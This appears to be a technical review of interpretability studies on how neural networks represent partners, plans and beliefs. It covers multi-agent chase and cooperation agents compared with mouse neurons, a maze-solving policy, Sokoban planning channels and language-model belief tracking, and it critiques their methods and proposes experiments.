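The first columns of W_X and W_Y contain the weights of the two sums, one in each network, that vary together most strongly. Each later pair of columns does the same among directions orthogonal to the earlier ones. The diagonal matrix Δ contains the strength with which each pair of sums varies together.

Suppose, for example, that the chaser has two units with activations (s + u)/√2 and (s − u)/√2, and the explorer has two with activations (s + w)/√2 and (s − w)/√2. Here s, u and w are independent with variance 1, and only s occurs in both networks. Every entry of C is then ½. The decomposition gives both networks the weights (1/√2, 1/√2), and the chaser's weighted sum is s. The remaining direction, with weights (1/√2, −1/√2), gives u. The chaser therefore has one shared dimension and one unique dimension, although both its units contribute equally to each.

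Two unrelated recordings also show some correlation by chance. Zhang and colleagues therefore shifted one network's recording in time relative to the other's by 10,000 random amounts and repeated the analysis for each shift. They counted a dimension as shared only if both its covariance and its correlation exceeded 97.5% of the values from the shifted recordings. They then removed the shared dimensions and described the remaining unique activity using principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance.

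The researchers applied the same analysis to neurons in the mouse dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a region near the front of the brain that helps regulate social behaviour. When two mice interacted freely, shared dimensions accounted for about 30% of the variance in inhibitory neurons and about 5% in excitatory ones. When a solid divider separated the mice, the researchers found no significant shared dimensions.

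The trained chasers and explorers also had significantly more shared dimensions than the non-social pairs. That comparison is weak by itself, because the non-social agents received no information about their partners. The same problem weakens the finding that a classifier could read the partner's approaches and escapes from the social agents' activity but not from the non-social agents'. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested non-social agents that could see the partner, either within the usual 7 × 7 field or across the whole arena. These agents had almost no shared dimensions, so receiving similar input is not enough to produce them.

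Even with this control, shared dimensions could appear without either network representing anything about its partner beyond its position. The training procedure penalised large weights, which pushes the weights of useless inputs towards zero. A non-social agent would therefore learn to ignore its partner's position, because that input does not help with its task. Social agents use their partner's position, so both networks are likely to respond to the distance between the agents, which is the same for both.

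### Removing the shared dimensions

To find out whether the chaser needed this activity, Zhang and colleagues removed its ten strongest shared dimensions at every step, just before the network computed its action. If P is the matrix whose columns are the ten sets of weights, the altered activations are

h′ = (I − PPᵀ)h.

In the two-unit example, this subtracts the average of the two activations from each. Activations of 2 and 0 become 1 and −1, so the operation changes both units without silencing either.

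Chasers without these dimensions collided with the explorer significantly less often, kept it in view less of the time and stayed further away from it. For comparison, the researchers removed 25 other dimensions that together accounted for about as much variance. This did not significantly reduce any of the social behaviours, so the loss of activity alone does not explain the effect.

The comparison does not rule out the more ordinary explanation that the chaser could no longer tell where the explorer was. A chaser needs this information, and its shared dimensions probably encode it. The 25 control dimensions matched the shared ones in variance but may have had little influence on the choice of move. A more informative control would remove dimensions that affect the choice as strongly as the shared ones do but encode the chaser's own position. If the chaser then bumped into walls but still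 turned towards the explorer, the shared dimensions would have a specifically social role.

The altered activations may also be unlike any the network normally produces. The recurrent units replace negative sums with zero, so their activations are never negative, unlike the −1 in the example. The control removal has the same problem, so strange activations alone are less likely to explain the difference.

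The removal experiment acted on weighted sums of all 256 units, so it did not identify important single units. Zhang and colleagues did find that the units with the largest weights in the strongest shared dimension were mostly different from those with the largest weights in the strongest unique dimension. They did not silence those units directly, although they could have.

The researchers also measured how much of the activity feeding into the chaser's moves could be explained by the explorer's behaviour, after accounting for the chaser's own behaviour. This share grew during training, and chasers with a larger share achieved more collisions. If the comparison included agents at different stages of training, the correlation may only reflect that both rose during training.

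None of this is evidence about whether the chaser represents what the explorer sees. The agents have no heading, so the 7 × 7 field is presumably centred on the agent. If so, the agents see each other whenever they are at most three cells apart both horizontally and vertically, and neither can see the other without being seen. The hiders that Chen and colleagues studied could usually infer from seeing the seeker that it saw them, but here that inference would never fail. A unit that responded exactly when its agent was seen would therefore be indistinguishable from one that responded to any non-zero number in the partner list.

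The researchers draw a much broader conclusion in UCLA Health's *Study finds parallels between biological and artificial intelligence social behavior*, calling the result a fundamental principle of how any intelligent system processes social information. The evidence comes from one region of the mouse brain and a few games. Zhang and colleagues found shared dimensions in three further games, including one with LSTM agents and realistic demands on vision and stamina, so the result does not depend on one design. But two networks that respond to each other's movements will almost inevitably have some activity in common, whatever their internal workings. The removal experiment provides more evidence about mechanism than the resemblance to mice does.

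### Agents that must act together

The group's next study, *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), silenced individual units. The researchers trained pairs of mice, separated by a transparent, perforated divider, to poke their noses into two ports at nearly the same time. Both mice received water only if they poked within 3 seconds of each other, an interval the researchers shortened to 0.75 seconds over thirty sessions.

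Of the 38 pairs, 76% came to coordinate better than chance. Mice that reached the port early learned to wait for their partner. When the researchers replaced the divider with an opaque one, the mice almost stopped waiting and coordination worsened.

Jiang and colleagues recorded 12,798 neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region involved in social decisions. Some neurons responded to the mouse's own distance from its port and others to the partner's distance. With the opaque divider, the proportion responding to the partner's position fell by 76%, compared with 23% for the mouse's own position. Silencing the region with light for one second before a poke reduced the success rate, while silencing it for one second afterwards had no effect on the next trial. This shows that the region matters at the moment of decision, but not that the partner-related neurons were responsible, because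 the light silenced neurons of every kind.

The artificial agents allowed a more selective test. Two agents moved on opposite sides of a barrier, each with a port and a water location. The port and water could appear in different cells from trial to trial, so an agent couldn't succeed by repeating a fixed sequence of moves. A trial was correct if the agents reached their ports within two steps of each other. The agents earned 4 points for each correct trial and lost 0.5 for each missed one and 0.1 for each step.

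Like the chasers, each agent had 256 recurrent units and learned by PPO. It first learned to fetch water alone, for 4,000 iterations of 4,000 steps, and then to cooperate, for another 4,000 iterations of the same length. Trained agents stood still or stepped back when their partner was far from its port. Removing the partner's position from an agent's input substantially reduced the number of correct trials, but it made no difference to agents that had only learned to fetch water alone.

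The network's estimate of future reward also came to depend on the partner. In cooperative agents, it rose when the partner poked, but only if the agent was within about two steps of its own port. This makes sense because a partner's poke can lead to reward only if the agent can still arrive in time. But a unit that affected only this estimate, like one that affected only V in the food-competition agent, would not influence the agent's actions.

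### Silencing the "hold" and "proceed" units

An agent near its port should proceed if its partner is also near its own port, and hold if its partner is far away. Jiang and colleagues looked for units related to each decision. They defined "proceed" units as those whose activation was significantly correlated with both agents' distances from their ports and was higher when both agents approached. "Hold" units were those whose activation was correlated with the difference between the two distances and was higher when the agent was near and its partner far away. Both kinds were more common in cooperative agents than in agents that had learned only to fetch water alone.

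The researchers silenced increasing numbers of proceed or hold units, up to twenty, in ten pairs of agents. Silencing either kind reduced the number of correct trials. Silencing proceed units cut the total number of pokes by 73% without increasing missed trials, whereas silencing hold units increased missed trials and left the total nearly unchanged. Silencing the same number of random units had little effect, as did silencing enough random units to match the variance of the selected ones.

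Of these studies, this one comes closest to the proposed search for perspective-taking units. The researchers selected units by what they responded to rather than by the damage caused by silencing them, and they found the same pattern across separately trained pairs. Silencing the two groups of units also had different effects. An agent with its hold units silenced still poked about as often as before, but at the wrong times, as expected if those units hold the agent back until its partner arrives.

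It is less certain what each unit responds to. The table shows idealised responses of four kinds of unit.

| Agent's distance from its port | Partner's distance from its port | Own-position unit | Partner-position unit | Proceed unit | Hold unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | Near | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Near | Far | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Far | Near | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Far | Far | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last two kinds combine the positions of both agents, but correlations can make an own-position unit look like either of them. Let a be the agent's distance from its port and b its partner's, and suppose a unit's activation is −a. If the two distances vary equally and independently, the unit's correlation with b − a is 1/√2, or 0.71. It would easily qualify as a hold unit, although it carries no information about the partner.

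The same unit could also qualify as a proceed unit. Cooperative agents approach their ports together, so their distances to the ports are correlated. If that correlation is 0.5, a unit that tracks only the agent's own distance also has a correlation of 0.5 with the partner's distance. Agents that fetch water alone have no reason to synchronize their approaches, so fewer of their units would qualify this way. Proceed units could therefore become more common with cooperation even if no unit's tuning changed. Varying one distance while holding the other fixed would avoid this problem. Each distance ranges from about 0 to 8, so testing every pair of distances takes only 81 combinations.

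The silencing results help narrow the possibilities more for hold units than for proceed units. An agent has no separate action for poking and pokes by moving to the port. Silencing units that encode how close the agent is to its port, or that drive its last few steps there, would therefore reduce the number of pokes just as silencing the proceed units did. A researcher could test this by placing the partner permanently at its port and varying only the agent's own position. If an agent without proceed units still failed to move to its port, the units would probably be needed for movement rather than for combining the agent's position with its partner's.

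Removing hold units shifts the agent's pokes to the wrong moments. Silencing own-position units would not obviously have this effect, because it should reduce the number of pokes instead. Silencing partner-position units could have it, since an agent cannot time its poke without information about where its partner is. The experiment is therefore good evidence that some hold units carry information about the partner that the agent uses. It is weaker evidence that any single unit represents the decision to hold.

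Even a perfect hold unit would track only where the partner is. The agents can always see each other directly, so whether the partner can see the agent never varies, and no experiment can map a unit's response to it. The mouse experiment has a similar limitation, because an opaque divider prevents both mice from seeing each other. The partner-related neurons that stop responding may do so only because they have lost their input.

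### Units that respond to both self and other

A different approach looks for units that respond the same way to an agent's own state and to its partner's. The idea comes from mirror neurons, which were first described in macaques and fire both when an animal performs an action and when it watches another perform it. Wyrick (2025), in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, reports similar units in small artificial networks and suggests that they could give AI systems something like empathy.

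The networks chose moves in the game Frog and Toad. Crossing the rough ground costs both characters energy, and neither can get far alone because the scene scrolls only when both move forward. Frog can hop, jump for a fly, leap five spaces or give Toad energy. Wyrick generated about six million game states from random play, used a hand-written rule to label each with a good move, and trained the networks to reproduce the labels. This was supervised learning, and the networks had no memory. No second network played Toad, so the other agent was only part of the input.

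To score a unit, Wyrick compared its average activation in three kinds of state: neither character in distress, only Frog in distress and only Toad in distress. The mirror score is the smaller of the two increases,

score = min(μ_Frog − μ_none, μ_Toad − μ_none),

where μ is the average activation in each kind of state. A unit therefore gets a high score only if both characters' distress raises its activation. In a network with two hidden layers of 17 units, which chose the labelled move in 92% of test states, Wyrick identified four candidates in the first layer. One had an average activation of 0.005 with neither in distress, 0.048 with Frog in distress, 0.040 with Toad in distress and 0.101 with both.

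The way the game encodes its characters could produce this pattern without any representation of self or other. In the input, 4 stands for Frog hopping, 5 for Toad hopping and 9 for either character in distress. A unit that added the two characters' numbers and subtracted 9 would output 0 when both are hopping, 4 when only Toad is in distress, 5 when only Frog is and 9 when both are. The activations of all four of Wyrick's candidates increase in this same order.

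The encoding also suggests a test, because two different situations give the same sum. Helping is coded as 8, so Frog helping while Toad hops gives 8 + 5 = 13. Frog hopping while Toad is in distress gives 4 + 9 = 13. A unit that only adds the numbers should respond equally to both, while a unit for distress should respond only to the second. Giving each state its own input, as the food-competition agent's grids do, would remove this ambiguity.

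An untrained network would probably contain units with positive mirror scores too. A random unit's activity is about as likely to rise as to fall when a given character is in distress. If its responses to the two characters were independent, activity would rise for both in about a quarter of units. But both characters move through the same 32 cells, so the two responses depend partly on the same weights and tend to rise or fall together, which raises that share towards a half. Wyrick compares networks at different stages of training but does not report scores for untrained ones.

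Wyrick also averages the scores into an index for the whole network. The published figures match only if the average includes the four output units, which give the probability of each move. An output unit can score highly because its move is more often the correct one under the labelling rule when either character is in distress, so a high index may partly reflect the labels. The index peaked early in training and then declined while the network kept improving. Wyrick suggests that the most flexible representations are needed early in training. A simpler explanation is that a network has to distinguish Frog's distress from Toad's as it gets better at the game, because the best response is often different.

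Wyrick traced how the candidates might influence behaviour by following the largest positive weights, but did not silence any units. In the second layer, one unit receives most of its positive input from the four candidates and strongly favours leaping, which Wyrick interprets as self-preservation. Another favours helping and receives input only from two first-layer units that respond mainly to Toad's distress. Wyrick attributes empathy to a third unit, which favours helping and receives input from both the candidates and the distress units.

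Multiplying each first-layer unit's weight by its average published activation when Toad is in distress gives its average contribution to this last unit. The three mirror candidates with positive weights contribute about 0.0032 in total, and the two units that respond mainly to Toad contribute about 0.0094, so about three quarters of the positive input comes from units that distinguish Toad from Frog. Silencing the mirror candidates might reduce leaping more than helping, which would count against the claim that they support empathy.

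A unit that responds equally to both characters would also be of little use for perspective taking. The food-competition agent has to distinguish what it sees from what the Dominant sees. It always sees the food at the start of an episode, so a unit that responded whenever either agent saw the food would always be active then and could not help the agent choose. Frog and Toad have no point of view in this game because the network always receives the whole scene.

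### Separating a partner's position from its view

The UCLA experiments lack a condition in which the partner's view changes while its position stays the same. The partner needs a heading and a limited field of view, such as only the half of the arena in front of it. Obstacles alone would not be enough, because an obstacle that hides the agent from its partner also hides the partner from the agent. The network should still receive both positions and the partner's heading at all times, so that what the agent can see does not vary with what its partner can see.

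Suppose the agent is north of its partner, and the partner faces north and so sees the agent. If the partner turns to face south, or the agent moves to the partner's south, the partner no longer sees the agent. If both happen, it still does. A unit that tracks the partner's view should therefore change its activation after either change alone and return to its original activation after both. A unit that tracks relative position should not respond to the turn, and one that tracks heading should not respond to the agent's move.

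The task must also reward the agent for tracking whether its partner can see it. The cooperation game could do this, because a partner that sees the agent can wait for it before poking, but the agent must do all the waiting if its partner can't see it. Jiang and colleagues made one agent in a pair blind to the other, but nothing in the sighted agent's input showed that its partner was blind. If the input included the partner's heading, the agent could infer whether the partner sees it, and researchers could test this inference on combinations of position and heading absent from training.

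The researchers would have to compare the units' activations before the partner reacts, because a partner that sees the agent soon behaves differently, and a unit could respond to that behaviour rather than to the partner's view. They could make the partner follow the same recorded path in both conditions for the first few steps. If a unit's activation during those steps differs depending on whether the partner can see the agent, they could then swap its value between the two conditions. An agent given the "seen" value when its partner cannot see it should leave more of the waiting to that partner and miss more trials as a result.

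A partial version of this test may be possible without training new agents. One of the additional games that Zhang and colleagues analysed comes from Melting Pot, Google DeepMind's collection of multi-agent tasks. In it, a "capturer" pursues a "gatherer" that collects apples and acorns, and each agent's network has 128 LSTM units. Each agent sees nine cells ahead, five to either side and one behind, so a gatherer can see a capturer three cells in front of it or to its side, but not one three cells directly behind it. Zhang and colleagues looked for shared dimensions in these agents but did not compare cases where the gatherer can and cannot see the capturer. If the capturer's input image shows which way the gatherer is facing, researchers could keep both agents in the same cells, turn only the gatherer, and record which of the capturer's units respond. Representing this difference could plausibly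 help the capturer, since a gatherer that has not seen it is less likely to flee.

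## Networks in which internal parts were traced to an algorithm

Silencing hold units makes a cooperating agent act at the wrong moments, but it doesn't show how the network computes those units' values or how later units turn them into moves. Researchers have traced more of the computation in three other kinds of network: an agent that finds its way through mazes, agents that solve box-pushing puzzles, and language models that answer questions about short stories. Only the language models deal with what somebody can see, but the maze and puzzle agents learned from rewards, as the food-competition agent did.

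### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies an agent that other researchers had trained to find cheese in a maze. Its network has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million weights, and takes a picture of the whole maze as input. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

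To find where the network represents the cheese's location, the researchers examined the 128 channels at a point about halfway through it. Each channel is a 16 × 16 grid of activations. They moved the cheese around a maze, much as a spot of light is moved in receptive-field mapping, and inspected pictures of the grids by eye. In 11 channels, a patch of high activation followed the cheese.

The researchers then replaced the activations of these 11 channels with activations from a different maze. If the channels carry only the location of the cheese, the swap should affect the agent only when the cheese is in a different place in the second maze. They measured the effect at the square where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split. Over 200 mazes, the swap changed the agent's most likely move there in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the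 same place.

A second comparison was less favourable: across all the open squares of 30 mazes, swapping in activations from a random maze changed the agent's move probabilities by 1.26% on average. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the change was still 0.88%, about 70% as large. The channels must therefore carry other information that affects the agent's moves, perhaps about the walls. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the location of the cheese made almost no difference (0.54% and 0.60%).

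Mini and colleagues could also redirect the agent by changing only one of 32,768 activations. They set an activation in one of the channels, number 55, to a high value at the position corresponding to a chosen square. The agent often went towards that square and ignored the real cheese.

To measure this, they calculated the geometric mean of the step probabilities along the direct path to the chosen square. In mazes of 13 × 13 squares, the average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These scores reflect the probability of each step, not the agent's chances of arriving. If a ten-step path has a score of 0.695, the agent has about a 2.6% chance (0.695¹⁰) of following it exactly, though it may still arrive after a detour. Squares far from the route to the top-right corner were the hardest to reach.

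Placing real cheese on the chosen square worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese. Subtracting the difference between the activations with and without cheese usually made the agent behave as if the cheese were hidden, but adding it did not make the agent seek the cheese more strongly. The researchers did not explain this asymmetry. They identified a variable that the network uses but not the algorithm that uses it, because they did not work out how earlier layers locate the cheese or how later layers turn its location into a route around the walls.

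### Reading a plan square by square

In the box-pushing game Sokoban, the player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible. The agents in these studies use a network that Arthur Guez and colleagues designed in 2019. It has three convolutional LSTM layers with 32 channels each, and every channel has one activation for each square of the board. Before each move, the network runs through its three layers three times, and each run is called a "tick". The network has no explicit model of the game, so it was unclear whether the agents plan ahead or rely on rules of thumb.

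Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes to predict what the agent would later do at each square. One probe predicted whether the agent would push a box off the square, and in which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would step onto the square, and from which side. Each probe used only the 32 activations at that square and did far better than a probe on the raw input. Adding the activations at the eight neighbouring squares hardly improved accuracy, so the network stores the plan for each square at that square.

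Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues saw these routes grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at a time, and the network sometimes replaced a route that ran into an obstacle. When the researchers made the agent stand still for its first five moves, which gave the network 15 extra ticks, the plan became steadily more accurate. The board did not change meanwhile, so the improvement came from the network's own computation.

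"Planning" covers several claims that need separate evidence. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) lists them, including that the representations predict several steps ahead, that the network refines them from tick to tick, and that it revises plans that won't work. Bush and colleagues support the last claim mainly with examples.

To test whether the agent follows the plan, the researchers built puzzles with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations along the short route, and the direction for the appropriate move at the start of the long one. With edits for the agent's own path, the agent solved the puzzle by the long route in 90–99% of cases, depending on the layer. Edits for a box's path worked in 56% of cases in the first layer, rising to 81% in the third. Random directions of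 similar size worked in about 30% of cases on average, but in only 4% for box paths in the third layer, which makes that comparison the most convincing.

*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) applies the probe for the agent's path to other Sokoban networks. At first, the plan in a two-layer network was less complete than the plan in a deeper one, but it caught up within a few moves, and the two networks solved almost the same share of puzzles. A network with fewer layers can apparently spread the same planning over several moves.

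### How the plan grows

Probes show that a plan exists, but not how the network builds it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read the plan without probes. They examined all 96 channels of an agent with the same design and labelled 75 of them. Twenty channels each stand for pushing a box in one direction, and ten for moving the agent in one direction. A high activation at a square means that the push or move will happen there. Another 29 channels combine several directions. The researchers call these 59 channels "path channels". The other 16 labelled channels mark objects or the next move.

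The labels describe future moves as well as the present board. For the box channels, a regression on the present board and the future moves gave a correlation of 66% with the activations, while the present board alone gave less than 20%. The labels are not exact, since even the unlabelled channels reached 40%. Each channel's activation map is also shifted by a square or two from the board, so the researchers had to align the maps first. Anyone mapping a convolutional unit could mistake such a shift for a preference for neighbouring squares.

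Because the channels have clear meanings, the researchers could work out what the weights between them do. Suppose a box is in column 2 of an otherwise empty row and its target is in column 7. The agent has to push the box right from columns 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The network builds this plan as follows.

First, kernels that detect boxes and targets activate the "push right" channel at both ends of the route, in columns 2 and 6. Other kernels then extend this activation along the route. A box pushed right from column 2 arrives in column 3, so one kernel passes activation from each square to the next one on the right. A box in column 6 must have come from column 5, so another kernel passes activation to the left. After one round, columns 2, 3, 5 and 6 are active, and after two rounds the route is complete. Extending it from only one end would take four rounds. The one-square shift in these kernels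 encodes what a push does, so the network has learned part of a model of the game.

Weaker kernels pass activation to the channel for a different direction, so a route can turn when it can't continue straight. Walls and targets add negative activation, which stops the route from growing past them. If a route hits a wall, the extension kernels carry the negative activation back along it and erase its last few squares, leaving room for an alternative.

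When two routes compete, the channels for different directions inhibit each other at the same square until only the stronger one remains active. This would suppress a needed push when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions at different times. The network therefore stores the later push in a separate "long-term" channel, which is not part of this inhibition, and transfers it out after the first push.

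The channels for the agent's movement copy the box's route, shifted by one square because the agent stands behind the box. They also compute the agent's path to the box. Later channels pick out the move at the agent's current square and pass it to the output.

### Testing the planning account

Taufeeque and colleagues tested individual steps of this account. In a puzzle with two equally good routes, they removed the connections through which "down" and "right" inhibit each other, and both routes stayed active. To test whether negative activations erase failed routes, they made those activations positive, which prevented the erasure in 85% of cases in the long-term channels and 49% in the short-term ones. The short-term figure may be lower because competition between directions also produces negative activations in those channels.

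The account also leads to a prediction that one would not guess from the agent's behaviour. The agent normally takes short routes, but according to the account it does so only because their two ends meet sooner. To test this, the researchers started the network with two nearly finished routes in its memory, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each missing two squares. The agent took the longer route, but it took the shorter one when the longer was missing three squares and the shorter two.

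Larger boards provided another test. The agent had trained on 10 × 10 boards, and on much larger ones its plans faded before they reached the target. Suppose that each extension keeps 80% of the activation. After 15 squares, only 0.8¹⁵, or 3.5%, is left. Multiplying the kernels by 1.2 raises the share kept to 96%, which leaves 54% after 15 squares. Multiplying them by 1.4 raises it to 112%, so the activation grows with distance. In the real network, strengthening the kernels that update the memory by a factor of 1.2 allowed the agent to solve one type of puzzle at sizes up to 25 × 25 instead of 15 × 15, and another at 40 × 40. (The main text of the paper gives the factor for the 40 × 40 puzzle as 1.4, but the appendix gives 1.2 and describes how a factor of 1.4 left the plan stuck in a loop.)

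The researchers also edited the channels to make the agent take a different move. This worked in 86% of cases with the box channels and 53% with the agent channels. Edits based on probes worked in 83% and 21% of cases, respectively. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that probes also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The 3-point difference for the boxes is too small to support this, but the 32-point difference for the agent's moves is large. Edits to the channels for the next move worked in about 99% of cases, which is less informative because those channels lie just before the output.

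A single channel has a clear meaning, but the agent depends on groups of them. When the researchers erased what the 59 path channels had stored from the previous step and let the network recompute them from the current board, the share of puzzles solved fell by 58%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 11%, and doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41%. Each direction has several channels, partly because activation can travel only one square per convolution and copies in successive layers let a plan grow faster. Because of these copies, silencing one channel might do little damage even though it is part of the mechanism.

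Taufeeque and colleagues labelled the channels of only one network by hand. In four others with different random starting weights, an automatic method found similar numbers of box and agent channels and the same kind of extension kernels. The account still doesn't explain how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan.

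### How language models track beliefs

The planning account contains no other agent. The best-studied example of a mechanism that uses who can see whom is in language models, which learn mainly by predicting text. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, gave such models short stories about two people. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if that person could not know. Most of the experiments used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 70 billion weights, and 80 pairs of stories whose questions it answered correctly.

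A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token has a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to these numbers. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. A head computes a "query" from the later token and a "key" from each earlier token, and copies most from the tokens whose keys best match the query.

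According to Prakash and colleagues, the model first labels each person, container and drink by its order in the story. Bob, the bottle and beer are each "first", and Carla, the cup and coffee are each "second". The model also stores the labels of the person and the container at the drink's token. A question about Carla and the cup then produces the labels "second person, second container" at the end of the text. An attention head matches these to the labels stored with the drink and retrieves the drink's own label, "second drink". Later heads use that label to retrieve the word "coffee".

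The researchers call each of these retrievals a "lookback". For each lookback, the model first makes two copies of a label. One copy, the address, stays beside the information to be retrieved, and the other, the pointer, moves to where the model needs that information.

The researchers tested the account with activation patching. In the original story, the right answer is "coffee", the second drink. In another story, Carla's sentence comes first, all the drinks are new, and the right answer is "tea". The researchers copied the last token's activations from the second story into the first. If the model has already retrieved the word, it should now answer "tea". If it has only the label "first drink", it should look up the first drink of the original story and answer "beer", which is wrong for both stories.

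As expected, copying the activations at layers 34 to 52 produced "beer", and copying them after layer 56 produced "tea". If the model simply carried the answer forward, copying the activations should not produce "beer" at any layer.

As the account predicts, exchanging the labels of people and containers where they first appear does not change the answer, because the pointer and the address both change and still match. When the researchers kept the address fixed, the pointer led to the wrong drink, which the account also predicts.

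### The step that uses who can see whom

Some of the stories add that Bob can observe Carla's actions. The model should then answer that Bob believes the cup contains coffee, instead of "unknown". Prakash and colleagues propose a third lookback for these stories, in which the model creates a label for the visibility relation at the sentence that states it. Later tokens use a copy of the label to look back and retrieve information about the person observed.

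To test this, the researchers took a story in which one person cannot see the other and copied in activations from a version in which that person can. Copying the activations for the visibility sentence changed the model's answer at layers 10 to 23. Copying the activations for the question and answer changed it only after layer 31. Between layers 23 and 31, neither swap changed the answer alone, but doing both did. The researchers attribute this gap to a mismatch between pointer and address, since each swap changed only one of them.

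This evidence is weaker than the "beer" result because simple copying could also explain it. If the model copies the visibility information from one place to the other gradually over layers 24 to 31, a swap at only one place during those layers would leave a mixture of old and new information, so it could fail. Swapping both would work because it replaces all the relevant information. The experiment does show where the model holds the information and when it moves.

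The researchers were also unsure what the third lookback retrieves. Blocking attention from the visibility sentence to earlier sentences suggested that it retrieves the label of the person observed, but they could not confirm this with only two people in the story. Stories with three people might settle the question, but none of the three models they tried could reliably solve three-person stories that involve visibility.

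*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) provides partial confirmation in smaller models. In its stories, two people paint the same object different colours, and an observer sees only one of them. Changing which painter the observer saw changed the belief the model attributed to the observer in about 99% of cases. This shows that the answer depends on visibility, but Steele and colleagues did not find the part of the network responsible for that step or test the lookbacks directly.

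The lookback account turned out to be incomplete. When a story states what a character believes, the model doesn't need to infer the belief from visibility. The believed colour is still stored in much the same part of the activations as an inferred one, along with the true colour. A separate component selects which of the two colours the model gives as its answer. Replacing this component with its counterpart from another story switched the answer in every case, without bringing in that story's colour.

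The same study gives a reason for caution about probes. A probe on the colour token distinguished believed colours from real ones with perfect accuracy, but the part of that token's activations that controlled the answer did not encode this difference.

*Mechanist* (2026) identifies attention heads, termed "belief heads", in two families of language model and reports that they form during training at about the same time as the models become able to distinguish beliefs from facts. These heads may be part of the same process as lookbacks, but the paper does not test for lookbacks.

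### Why the account uses subspaces

Prakash and colleagues locate the labels in subspaces, which are sets of directions in the residual stream, rather than in single neurons. The residual stream is a running sum, so the model would give the same answers if its axes were rotated and the weights that read from it and write to it were adjusted to match. There is therefore no structural reason for a label to occupy one number in the stream.

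To find the directions, the researchers recorded activations from 500 examples and computed the independent directions along which they vary. They then trained a mask to select the directions whose replacement produces the answer the account predicts. If W is the projection onto the selected directions, h_o the original activations and h_c those from the other story, the new activations are

h_new = W h_c + (I − W) h_o.

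In the earlier example with two units, (v + n)/√2 and (v − n)/√2, suppose the original run has v = 1 and n = 1, so the activations are (√2, 0), and the other run has v = −1 and n = −1, with activations (−√2, 0). The direction for v is (1/√2, 1/√2). Replacing only the part along that direction gives (0, −√2), which is the state for v = −1 and n = 1. This changes visibility without changing n, which swapping either unit alone cannot do.

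Training can find directions that produce the desired answer even if the model does not normally use them. Steele and colleagues therefore compared their results with random subspaces. They also removed the selected directions from ordinary runs, and the model stopped giving the corresponding answers. Prakash and colleagues tested the mask on separate examples. They also swapped the whole residual stream, which needs no training, and found the same layers. In a different set of stories, however, the model seemed to use the same kinds of label in different subspaces, so a subspace found with one kind of story may miss the same information in another.

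The Sokoban network could be explained in terms of single channels because an LSTM applies its gates and output function to each channel separately, so rotating the axes would change the computation. The same is true of the fully connected and LSTM layers of the food-competition agent. That agent might therefore also be explainable in terms of single units, but its units could still mix variables, as in the example.

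### What would count as an explanation of visibility

A mechanistic explanation has to identify the values a network computes, where they are, and how each leads to the next. A person should be able to follow the steps by hand and get the network's answer, including its mistakes. The Sokoban account does this for much of the plan and uses the weights themselves as evidence for several steps. The belief account gives a complete algorithm for stories without visibility, but it identifies the algorithm's values mostly by swapping activations. The maze study identifies only one of the values its network computes.

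Its tests are correspondingly less demanding, since many accounts imply that channels related to the cheese affect the agent's moves. The tests on the language model and the puzzle agent could easily have failed, because few accounts imply that the model will answer "beer" when both stories call for something else, or that the agent will prefer a route of 13 squares to one of 7. Their success is therefore strong evidence for a particular algorithm.

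The food-competition agent's algorithm has to begin earlier than a language model's, because the agent must work out who can see whom from two positions and a direction, whereas a language model gets this from a sentence. The agent may use the method in the worked example, in which four units like h each measure how far the food is ahead of the Dominant for one heading, and a later unit responds if all four are silent. It may instead have memorised many separate arrangements. Researchers could distinguish the two by leaving a fifth of the 2,400 arrangements out of training, for every starting row of the Subordinate. An agent that compares positions should judge most of these omitted arrangements correctly, while one that relies on memorised arrangements should do much worse.

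The candidate algorithm also predicts exactly how the agent should fail if someone changes its weights. The formula for unit h subtracts 4 when the Dominant is not facing north. Changing the weight for "north" from 4 to 2 and the constant from −4 to −2 would halve this number. The unit would respond to a north-facing Dominant as before, but it would also respond when the Dominant faces another way and the food is three or four rows to the north.

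There are 75 such pairs of positions. A Dominant facing south sees the food in none of them, and one facing east or west fails to see it in 45 for each direction. The agent should therefore refuse safe food in 75 + 45 + 45 = 165 arrangements and behave normally in the other 2,235. Memorising arrangements would not explain this particular set of mistakes.

A test like the one that produced "beer" could show what the agent remembers after it has turned away. In one run, the Dominant faces north in row 1 and the food is in row 2. In another, the Dominant faces north in row 3 and the food is in row 4. The Dominant sees the food in both runs, so the agent should stay away each time. The researcher then copies values from the second run into the first, but only for the LSTM units or directions that carry the Dominant's position.

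If the agent remembers the two positions and works out visibility when it needs it, its memory after the swap combines a Dominant in row 3 with food in row 2. The food is behind the Dominant, so the agent should go and eat it, which it would not do in either original run. If later layers rely on a stored answer about whether the Dominant sees the food, the swap should change nothing, because the answer is "seen" in both runs.
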